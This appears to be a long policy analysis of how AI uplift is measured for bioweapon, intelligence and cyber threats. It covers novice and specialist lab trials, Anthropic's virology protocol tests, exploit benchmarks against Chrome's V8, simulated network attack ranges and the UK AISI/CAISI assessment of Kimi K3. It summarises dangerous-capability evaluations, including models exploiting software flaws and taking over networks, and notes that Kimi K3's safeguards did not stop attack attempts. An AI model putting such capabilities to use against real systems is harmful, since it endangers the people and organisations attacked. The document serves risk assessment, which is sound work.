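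Romero-Severson and colleagues would give up on statistical significance in these studies, because people vary so much in aptitude and motivation, and instead collect detailed observations of how volunteers use the models. In their preparatory work, a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and audio kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Observations like this can explain a failure, but an official deciding whether a model has crossed a numerical threshold still needs a comparison between groups. Active Site collected both kinds of evidence, and its detailed records later changed the interpretation of its main result.

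### Why good answers did not lead to success at the bench

A lack of tacit skill is one common explanation, but it can't be the only one. Tacit skill is the know-how that people acquire through practice, such as recognising healthy cells or keeping a sample free of contamination, and it is hard to convey in text. Consistent with this explanation, both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. However, more than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which depends heavily on tacit skill, while most people in both groups failed at molecular cloning, which requires more planning at a computer.

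The volunteers also may not have used the models well. Two in five never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat novices who were using models. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25%. When participants with AI were completely confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. Such mistakes matter more in a laboratory than on a test, because a novice may spend days on a bad plan before finding out.

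Using the models more does not seem to help novices do better. In the Active Site trial, heavy users did not clearly outperform light users in cell culture. The AI group became less convinced between the second week and the eighth that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

Some of that disappointment was justified, because the models often gave wrong advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the volunteers' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on molecular cloning. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 had requested materials for this task, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people completed the task, so it looked as if 44 had started with the right materials and then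 failed in the laboratory work.

According to the notebooks, many volunteers requested several options, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used a combination of materials that could not have worked, and another four chose an unsuitable method. The other 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. So 31 people failed at planning, which they could have done entirely on a computer, and 17 failed afterwards.

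If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, it shows how much a model could improve a novice's chances without teaching any manual skill.

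Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They conclude that future trials could find greater uplift. The 2025 result is therefore a weak basis for clearing a model released in late 2026.

Newer models still have trouble with some laboratory decisions. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave five of them records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the scoring criteria. The score is low partly because the researchers, from the start-up Gamow Labs, reworked tasks that proved too easy. They also found, by giving one-sentence hints, that the models had the necessary knowledge. An experienced biologist might supply such a hint without thinking,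 but a novice usually couldn't.

Test designers are also trying to make question tests more like real laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. Older tests often use charts and images that scientists had selected for publication, so they may leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous pictures that a beginner faces. The OpenAI and Gamow Labs tests both measure models working without a human partner, so they can suggest whether advice has improved but cannot measure uplift.

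### Trials take longer than model releases

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. METR, one of whose researchers helped run it, compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. METR thinks a shortage of skilled people is a bigger obstacle than money. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethical approval and finding volunteers.

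According to METR, developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. An eight-week trial takes longer than that. By METR's count, four new frontier models launched during this trial. The volunteers received two of them, GPT-5 with about two weeks left and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The results came out in February 2026, almost six months after the last session.

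The volunteers could also switch freely among three companies' models, as a real attacker could. But company thresholds apply to one developer's model at a time, so if the trial had found a large uplift, it would have been hard to tell which model had crossed a threshold.

METR proposes running trials about twice a year, alongside quicker question tests for every new model. The trials would check whether high scores on the question tests still overstate what novices can do in the lab. If a trial found more uplift than expected, a developer could strengthen the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers. METR accepts that this would mean some months of higher risk. It says the proposal does not suit releases that cannot be reversed, such as those of open-weight models. It also wants developers to build and test safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

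A twice-yearly trial of Active Site's size would still probably miss a doubling from a low baseline. Detecting one with a two-sided test would take about 700 people in total. At the same cost per person, that would be almost $9 million, though METR says most of the costs are fixed, so the real cost should be lower. A trial with an easier task would cost less because it would need fewer people. If 30% of the internet group could complete the task, about 40 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling to 60%. But easier tasks are less like the work a real attacker would have to do.

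METR also suggests that, if decision-makers needed constant evidence, researchers could keep one trial running and recruit new volunteers as new models appeared. Results would come sooner, but each model might have only a small group of users, which would reduce the statistical power for that model.

Active Site has said it intends to repeat its trial, but no team appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. For now, an official judging a new model has to combine laboratory results from August 2025 or earlier with newer question-and-answer tests, and estimate how much the laboratory results would have changed with better advice.

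## Measuring how much AI speeds up specialists and state programmes

The trials with novices measured how many people finished a task. Assessing a state weapons programme requires a different measure, because its scientists would probably succeed without AI. A model could still save them time, money or staff, or let them attempt a design that was previously beyond them. Research acceleration is the time saved, usually given as a ratio. A programme that takes two years with a model instead of four has run twice as fast.

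Governments care how much AI speeds up a programme because they need time to notice the programme and respond. If AI also lets a programme use fewer staff and run fewer failed experiments, the programme leaves fewer signs for a foreign intelligence service to find. A trial that only counts successes would miss these reductions in time, staff and failed experiments if everyone succeeds in the end.

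### Bottlenecks

Suppose a programme takes 100 weeks. Its staff spend 60 of them on reading, design, planning and data analysis, and 40 on physical work. If AI makes the desk work ten times faster, that part takes 6 weeks. The physical work still takes 40, so the programme finishes in 46 weeks, about 2.2 times faster. More generally, if AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone:

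> overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s]

In the example, this is 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.06). Computer engineers know the formula as Amdahl's law. It gives these results for other programmes:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that work runs 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if it runs 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 |

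A much better model does little to speed up a programme that spends most of its time on physical work. In a weapons programme, that work usually includes obtaining equipment and materials, fitting out a site, running experiments, repeating the ones that fail, increasing production and testing the product. Some of it involves waiting for organisms to grow or deliveries to arrive.

The formula can also underestimate or overestimate the speedup. If better planning halved the physical work by preventing failed experiments, the programme in the example would take 26 weeks and run 3.8 times faster. But if the scientists already did much of their planning while waiting for experiments, faster planning would save less time than the formula predicts.

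For the same reason, one person's productivity gain is a poor guide to how much a whole programme speeds up. When Anthropic surveyed 18 of its staff about Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, the median respondent reported that their productivity had doubled. In a later system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that doubling the pace of AI progress would take far more than a doubling of productivity, partly because extra research effort brings diminishing returns.

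### Trials with specialists

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 student-level participants. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. All participants wrote answers to five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and specialists marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

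GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither difference was statistically significant. It also saved no time, though most tasks took only 20 to 30 minutes, so there was little time to save. Only the experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so their larger gain could have come from that version rather than from their expertise.

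Anthropic has since run several trials with a much harder task, in which biologists with PhDs but no weapons background write a full laboratory protocol for producing a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders score each protocol and check it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic reported that biologists with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. It had said beforehand that a ratio above 2 would be an important sign of growing capability.

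That ratio compares marks on a written plan, not how fast the biologists worked. It also depends heavily on how well the comparison group scores. Participants had two days in an earlier trial of Opus 4 and four days in the Opus 4.5 trial. The average score with a model was about a third higher in the later trial, at 0.668 compared with 0.498. The ratio rose only from 1.82 to 1.97 because people with only the internet also scored higher, with Anthropic's figures implying an average of about 0.27 in the first trial and 0.34 in the second.

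Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos Preview with 28 people: 12 used that model, 10 used Opus 4.6 and 6 had only the internet. The Mythos group's protocols were significantly better than those of the internet group. The number of critical failures has fallen over the series, but not steadily:

| Model the biologists used | Days available | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
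| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 4.3 |

People who used Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those who used the older Opus 4.5. This could be because they had one day less, or it could be chance, since each group had only about ten people. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 failures in five further runs without a human partner, so the biologists did not clearly improve on what the model could do alone.

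Mythos Preview's result of 4.3 failures would have been an important signal by the standard Anthropic set for Opus 4.5, which was an average below 4.5. For Mythos Preview, the company lowered the mark to 1.8 on the grounds that the task involves a known, published procedure, and the result did not meet it. There is a good argument for the stricter mark, since one critical failure is enough to ruin the work, but changing it between models makes the two verdicts hard to compare.

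Nobody in the Mythos Preview trial wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. If Anthropic had counted only workable plans, it would have recorded no uplift. Counts of critical failures are more informative, because someone with the right experience might find a plan with two much easier to repair than one with seven.

In a separate trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological attack on paper. Outside experts judged no plan both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. All ten biologists had the model, so the experts had to infer its contribution from the plans. Anthropic's later test of Mythos 5 was closer to a real programme. It used five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models, and every plan again had critical gaps.

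These participants are still a poor substitute for a state's weapons scientists. According to Anthropic, experts in the field could consistently produce largely feasible scenarios, which suggests that asking them for a workable plan would reveal little about how much AI helps them. A better test would measure how much sooner they finish with AI, ideally in a laboratory. No public trial appears to have compared specialists doing laboratory work with and without AI.

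### Estimates of time saved

A trial can give participants a fixed amount of time and compare the quality of their work, or set a quality standard and compare how long they take to reach it. Anthropic's virology trials used the first design, which is easier to run but cannot measure how much AI speeds up the work. Anthropic has come closest to measuring this in a harmless exercise with Mythos 5, in which six biologists, each working with an expert in using language models, planned how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease.

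Anthropic reported that the teams took 16 hours. Graders estimated that the same plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. If 16 hours is two working days, the planning was about 36 times faster. If the graders meant days of work by one person, it was about 18 times faster, because each team had two people.

Both figures are rough because no team worked without the model, and the graders had to guess how long that would have taken. They also apply only to planning. If a project needs 72.5 days of planning and 200 days of laboratory work, cutting the planning to two days would make the whole project about 1.35 times faster.

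Three of the six teams in the exercise included specialists in plant disease, but two of the three teams without one scored higher than all of them on scientific quality and feasibility. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, though graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought they could not have completed the task without the model. They may be wrong, but the two exercises together suggest that a model can make up for much of a biologist's unfamiliarity with a neighbouring field, at least in writing a plan.

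The time saved does not count directly towards Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. An earlier version of the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" certain threat actors. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic acknowledged that many models already fit a literal reading of this wording because they make people more productive, and said it would probably revise it. The newer version covers models that can replace a scarce specialist, so the success of the teams without one does count. Anthropic said the first crop exercise gave the strongest sign of any single test that Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold. It decided that the model fell short, mainly because the model rarely came up with new ideas and showed poor strategic judgement. But Anthropic also concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams developing a new biological weapon and "materially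 increase their chances of success".

So a model can make a capable programme faster and more likely to succeed without crossing the threshold. METR made a similar criticism of how Anthropic assessed the risks of automated AI research in February 2026, arguing that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic restricted access to the biology abilities of Mythos 5 even though its written threshold would not have required it. An official who worries mainly about state programmes would need a threshold for time saved or for the chance of success.

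### Better laboratory methods

Some tests examine individual parts of a scientist's job. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, describes tests in which models wrote detailed laboratory protocols and answered questions about failed experiments. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. They take seconds to write one, while a human expert takes several hours. The institute's staff checked some of the protocols in a laboratory, which makes this stronger evidence than test scores alone.

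On troubleshooting, human experts scored 44% and the best models scored a little over 80%. Other AI models did the marking, and UK AISI says it is still working on how to check it. The institute also suggests that AI might cut the time needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes, from weeks to days. But the models it tested struggled to complete a whole design, so that estimate assumes the user can finish the work. The institute plans to measure more directly how AI affects the pace of research.

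AI can also improve scientists' methods. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) tested whether GPT-5 could improve molecular cloning, the DNA-joining technique that most novices in the Active Site trial failed at. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, and used harmless materials. In each round, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten changes to the joining step without scientific advice from people. Scientists carried out the changes and gave the model the results for the next round.

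After five rounds, and a separate single round on getting the DNA into bacteria, the combined method yielded 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA. Most of the gain came from the separate round, where a simple change in how the scientists handled the bacteria raised the yield more than 30-fold. OpenAI tested each proposal only once in early screening, and many of the promising ones did less well when retested. The final figure is more reliable because it comes from repeated experiments.

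The 79-fold gain in yield doesn't measure how much faster scientists can work, because it saves a lot of time if they are short of correct copies and almost none if they already have enough. GPT-5's speed hardly mattered, because each experiment took one or two days. Five rounds would take at least five days even if the model produced its ideas instantly. Robots can reduce the need for staff. When a robot that OpenAI's partners built ran an early version of the method, the relative improvement was nearly the same as when human scientists ran it, but the robot produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies.

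### Biological design models

Biological design models, like general chatbots, could help a weapons programme. They learn from large collections of DNA, RNA or protein sequences, and can then predict how a new sequence will behave or propose one with a desired property. Most novices would not know what to ask of such a model or what to do with its output, so the novice trials are a poor way to assess it.

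A more suitable test compares a model's predictions with laboratory results that are absent from its training data. Anthropic used such a test to compare its general models with ESM-2, a public model trained on proteins. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied 1,000 unpublished variants of the outer shell of a harmless virus, and the models estimated the chance that each variant would assemble properly. The score is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen working variant above a randomly chosen failed one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

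Claude models from Sonnet 4.6 onwards beat a simple application of ESM-2 by reasoning about the biology, without a specialised tool. This was a fairly easy baseline, because a specialist would probably get more out of ESM-2 by adapting it to the task. Anthropic notes that shell assembly is also the simplest property of the virus to predict. Success on this test doesn't show that a model could design a working virus with dangerous properties.

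Dyno also supplied a test of prediction and design that 57 skilled people had already taken. They had two to three hours to study measurements of some RNA sequences, predict the scores of others and propose better ones. Mythos 5 predicted more accurately than 90% of the people, and one of its attempts produced a sequence that beat the best human design. It had two hours, but a real programme could allow much longer. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a full day and reports on eight earlier attempts, its results improved on most measures.

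Other results suggest that testing a design model alone may miss much of its effect. Anthropic says Mythos 5 matched or beat skilled people at operating protein design tools, including choosing the tools and recovering from failed runs. Nine of the 14 targets in that study yielded strong drug candidates, and the company's protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold. Anthropic gives few details of how it calculated the tenfold figure. If the results hold up, people who aren't trained to use a design tool could have a general model run it for them.

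General models have also improved at the data analysis that supports this work. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview scored 82.6% on a set of 76 bioinformatics problems that at least one human expert had solved. The test scores only the final answer, so it gives no credit for a sound method and counts a lucky guess as correct.

### Specialists or novices

If officials can run only a few expensive trials, they have to decide whose uplift to measure. One argument for concentrating on specialists is that a trained team with a laboratory may need help with only one or two steps, so a model could help them succeed long before it could guide a beginner through the whole process. Another is that specialists can attempt new weapons that could do far more harm than the known ones.

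Specialists are better at catching a model's mistakes. In tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught more of its errors, while others carried them into later work. Many of the novices at Active Site had the same trouble and chose the wrong materials.

Some people with scientific training have already tried to misuse AI models. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had found several cases involving scientific researchers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses the milder label "biological misuse" for this category. The cases show that trained people are part of the threat, but not how large a part, because Anthropic sees only its own users and detects only some of the misuse.

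AI could add more attacks by helping novices than by helping specialists, because there are far more novices. Suppose 20 specialist groups each attempt an attack, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 10% to 20%. That adds two successful attacks on average. If 20,000 novices try and the model raises each one's chance from 0.01% to 0.03%, that adds four. With only 5,000 novices it adds one, which is fewer than the specialists add. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Specialists could also be the bigger problem despite adding fewer attacks, if each of their attacks would kill many more people.

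A model may also help people most in subjects they know least about. Anthropic reports that several experts who tested Mythos Preview had this impression, though one warned that people find it harder to notice errors outside their own field.

This dispute tends to overlook scientists who have general laboratory training but work outside the relevant field. They far outnumber the specialists in any one pathogen, and they already have much of the practical skill that novices lack. In the crop exercises, the models nearly closed the gap between these scientists and the specialists on a planning task. Officials would probably learn more from a laboratory trial with such scientists than from another trial with novices.

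State programmes may not need a company's permission to use its model. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model. Tests of safeguards are therefore less useful for judging the risk from states than from lone attackers, and the model's abilities without safeguards matter more.

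### Intelligence work

An intelligence service collects information, translates and sorts it, breaks codes, and judges what the results mean. Some of the public evidence on how AI affects this work comes from misuse that developers have detected. Anthropic found a group using Claude for espionage and linked it to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. The group using Claude targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. As well as hacking, it used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It also spent several days working out the design of a drone's vision system from stolen software.

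Anthropic describes the uplift in such cases as gains in speed, scale and depth. These are sensible things to look for, but the company was observing an operation and had no comparison group. A capable state service could have done much of the same work with more staff or more time. The case therefore shows which tasks the group gave to AI, but not how much AI sped up its work. The group also used models weaker than Mythos or Fable, so its experience is a poor guide to what the strongest models could do.

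Testers could measure how much AI helps analysts by giving two groups the same large pile of foreign-language documents, with a known set of important facts hidden in it, and letting only one group use AI. They could then compare the hours spent, the share of facts found and the number of false leads. An ordinary translation score would measure only part of AI's effect, because one mistranslated name may do more harm to an analyst's work than a hundred clumsy sentences. An agency would want to use its own analysts and real intercepted material to make the test realistic, so the results would probably be classified.

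The bottleneck calculation applies here too. If a model sorts documents 100 times faster but an analyst still has to read everything it selects, the analyst's reading time soon limits the overall speedup. In the operations Anthropic uncovered, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had collected.

Code-breaking research has fewer such limits. OpenAI observed in December 2025 that AI had made its most visible scientific progress in mathematics and similar fields, where researchers can check ideas without physical experiments. In 2026, AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics and found new results in cryptography. Looking for weaknesses in a cipher is largely mathematical work, so AI could speed up nearly all of it, which means p in the formula is close to 1.

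A new result in codebreaking helps an agency in practice only if it makes an attack fast enough for the agency's computers to complete, or if it reveals a flaw in how a particular product uses a cipher. Suppose the best known attack on a cipher takes 2^128 steps and AI finds one that is a thousand times faster. The new attack still needs about 2^118 steps, which would take around ten billion years at a billion billion steps per second.

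Uplift in codebreaking research is unusually hard to measure because nobody knows when human mathematicians would have made the same discovery without AI. Testers could give a model weakened ciphers with known flaws and compare how long it and human specialists take to break them, but success there might not carry over to ciphers that have resisted decades of attack. An agency that found a practical attack with AI would also have a strong reason to hide it, because its targets would change their codes if they found out.

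## Cyber tests: exploit tasks and simulated networks

Hacking is easier to test than laboratory work because a model can do the whole job itself. It runs commands, reads the output and tries again, and a program can often check within seconds whether the attack worked. Testers need no volunteers and can repeat an attempt cheaply. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of one long attempt on a simulated network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $1.9 million for Active Site's trial with novices.

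Testing the model alone suits ability thresholds such as OpenAI's Critical level for cyber, but it is less useful for judging uplift. A professional who corrects the model's mistakes could get further than the model would alone, and a beginner could hold it back, as some novices seem to have done in the biology studies. The tests also skip parts of a real attack. Many give the model a known flaw or a foothold inside the network, and few require it to choose a worthwhile victim, profit from what it steals or avoid being identified.

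The NSA's benchmark for covered frontier models is classified, so the public evidence comes from UK AISI, CAISI, universities and the developers.

### From short puzzles to whole networks

The shortest tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness to find hidden text called the flag. UK AISI has 96 of them, covering skills such as web hacking, cryptography and working out what a program does from its compiled code. The easiest suit a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest usually require more than ten years' experience.

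Models outgrew the public exercises of this type within months. In CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Kimi solved 40% of the tasks in CyBench and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced the following April, solved all of them.

Exploit benchmarks are harder. They start with a flaw in real software and test whether a model can write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 flaws that Google had already fixed in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model receives the faulty version, a description of the flaw and the fix, so the benchmark does not test whether the model can discover flaws.

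Earlier benchmarks often counted a crash as success, but a crash is a long way from control. ExploitBench divides the work into 16 milestones in five tiers, and this is how many of the 41 flaws three models could take to each tier:

| What the model managed | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
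| Gained some control inside V8's protective barrier | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Got past the barrier | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choosing (full code execution) | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A test that counted only triggered flaws would have put Mythos Preview moderately ahead of GPT-5.5. The last row matters most to an official worried about attacks on browsers, and there Mythos Preview leads 18 to 0.

A program, not an AI model, grades the results. For the harder milestones, it sets a new random challenge each time, such as a hidden number that the exploit must retrieve, so a model can't pass just by claiming success. Anthropic ran its own models and gave the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who checked them.

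Each model had three runs at each flaw, and a milestone counted if any run reached it, which raises the counts. A model with a 40% chance per run would succeed at least once in three runs 78% of the time. The rule is sensible for an attacker who can practise in private, and the runs were cheap. Mythos Preview's cost $204 each on average, or about $25,000 for the whole set, which comes to roughly $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws.

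The software around the model also affected the scores. GPT-5.5 never achieved full code execution with the standard test software, but it did on one flaw when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's own coding tool. Automatic reminders to keep going and submit partial work raised GPT-5.5's count in the third tier from 13 to 22. With the same reminders, the count for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended early with technical errors.

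A second benchmark, ExploitGym, covers 898 patched flaws in a wider range of software, including the Linux kernel. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks within a two-hour limit, and broke in by some route in 226. The lower figure better measures whether it can exploit a given flaw, but an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked. Some of the software's defences were off in these runs, so neither figure is a success rate against fully protected systems.

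Cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out many steps in sequence. UK AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 computers in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, including exploring the network, stealing passwords and moving between machines. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

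### The assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model. They published the first results a week after its release, shortly before the company planned to make the weights available for download. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for cyber work the month before, and with the leading American models:

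| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Higher; figure not in the text |
| Full code execution | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | Not stated | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 never achieved full code execution, so its 32% score must come from earlier milestones, not from taking over a browser in a third of cases. Its 8-point lead over GLM-5.2 shows that it gets further with a flaw, but neither model's score by itself shows whether an attacker would end up with a working exploit.

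Zero successes in 41 tasks do not prove that the true rate is zero. If Kimi K3 succeeded on 7% of such tasks, it would still fail all 41 about one time in twenty:

> 0.93^41 ≈ 0.05

A higher rate would make 41 straight failures even less likely, so 7% is a reasonable upper limit. That is far below the leading models' 20 in 41, or 49%. But the calculation treats the tasks as a random sample of flaws, and all 41 tasks come from one heavily defended piece of software, so the limit doesn't apply to how often Kimi K3 could exploit a neglected office server.

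The complete run on The Last Ones is harder to interpret. With one success in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from under 1% to about 45%. For an even chance of success, an attacker would need about 70 attempts if the rate were 1%, but only two if it were 45%. The gap between Kimi K3 and the best American model is clearer, because a difference as large as one success against seven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

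The average doesn't show how much the runs varied. If ten runs averaged 17 steps and one of them reached all 32, the other nine averaged about 15. Kimi K3 usually stalled around the middle and completed every step once. It would therefore meet a threshold that said a model "can" take over a small company network, but fall short of one that said it "can reliably" do so.

UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it access and tells it to attack. They switched off the American models' safeguards for the tests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so users could get this ability without removing them.

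### Putting different tests on one scale

CAISI gave Kimi K3 only some of the tests it had given other models, because of how Moonshot hosted the model. To compare models despite such gaps, CAISI pools results with a method inspired by item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. Simple averages could mislead by ranking a model higher because it took easier tests. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, choosing the values that best fit the record of successes and failures.

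CAISI's scale works like chess ratings. If a is the model's ability and d is the task's difficulty, both in points, the chance that the model solves the task is:

> P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((d − a) ÷ 400))

When a equals d, the chance is 50%. If a is 400 points above d, the odds are ten times higher, and if it is 200 points above, they are higher by a factor of the square root of ten, about 3.2. A model with a 50% chance on a task would therefore have about a 76% chance after improving by 200 points.

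A large gain in ability can produce almost no change in the score on a test that is much too easy or much too hard. A gain of 400 points raises a 50% chance of success to 91%, but it raises a 90% chance only to 99% and a 1% chance only to about 9%.

Suppose model A solves 50% of an easy set of tasks and 9% of a hard set. The hard set is then about 400 points more difficult. If model B attempts only the hard set and solves 50% of it, B is about 400 points ahead of A, and the formula predicts that B would solve 91% of the easy set. This prediction is possible because A attempted both sets.

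The method treats hacking as a single ability, and the Kimi K3 results show why that can mislead. The model could not fully exploit any of the tested flaws in V8, a hardened browser component, yet it once took over a whole simulated network. Its overall rating came from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' ratings drew on more tasks and more kinds of hacking, so CAISI gives Kimi K3 a wider confidence interval. That interval probably doesn't account for the possibility that skill with V8 may not predict how well a model does the rest of an attacker's work.

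The formula also fails at the extremes. If a model solves every task, a higher rating always fits the data better, so no finite rating fits best and testers have to add assumptions or harder tasks. UK AISI has already had this problem with the strongest models.

### Mythos Preview and the pace of improvement

In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model had solved 73% of the institute's expert-level exercises. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 of its 32 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

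The model failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary office systems, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack industrial controls.

UK AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. The difference between three and six could easily be luck, since the newer of two equally able models would lead by at least that much nearly one time in five. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that test before. A verdict on an early version of a model may therefore not hold for the version that the company eventually releases.

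To track progress over time, UK AISI estimates how long an expert would need for each short exercise, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which raises the implied yearly growth from a factor of about 2.8 to almost six. It appears to have published no newer estimate.

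Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed well above even the faster trend. UK AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a quicker pace. The estimated doubling time does not depend heavily on the choice of models, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single earlier model is left out. METR's separate results for software tasks imply a doubling about every 4.2 months.

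The measurements are least reliable for the newest models. Only six of the exercises would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest would take 12 hours, and few people have been timed on those six. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so its true limit could be 15 hours or 50.

### Budgets and effort

Part of elicitation is deciding how much to let a model think and try. Testers measure this in tokens, the small chunks of text a model reads and writes. For its trend, UK AISI capped each exercise at 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare new models with old ones. It allows up to 100 million for a range, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

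In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the strongest models' estimated task length from roughly two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite in May was 12 hours. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could do it.

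Newer models also make better use of a large budget, so a low cap understates progress. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger cap. A 60% steeper trend would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months, although UK AISI fitted the two trends to different periods. A developer that relied on the longer doubling time would set its early-warning level too close to the threshold.

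Better elicitation can improve a model's results as much as letting it use more tokens. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving one model's tools and instructions, which raised the model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved setup could match a typical earlier score with about 13% of the tokens. A foreign intelligence service could spend far longer on a model it wanted to use.

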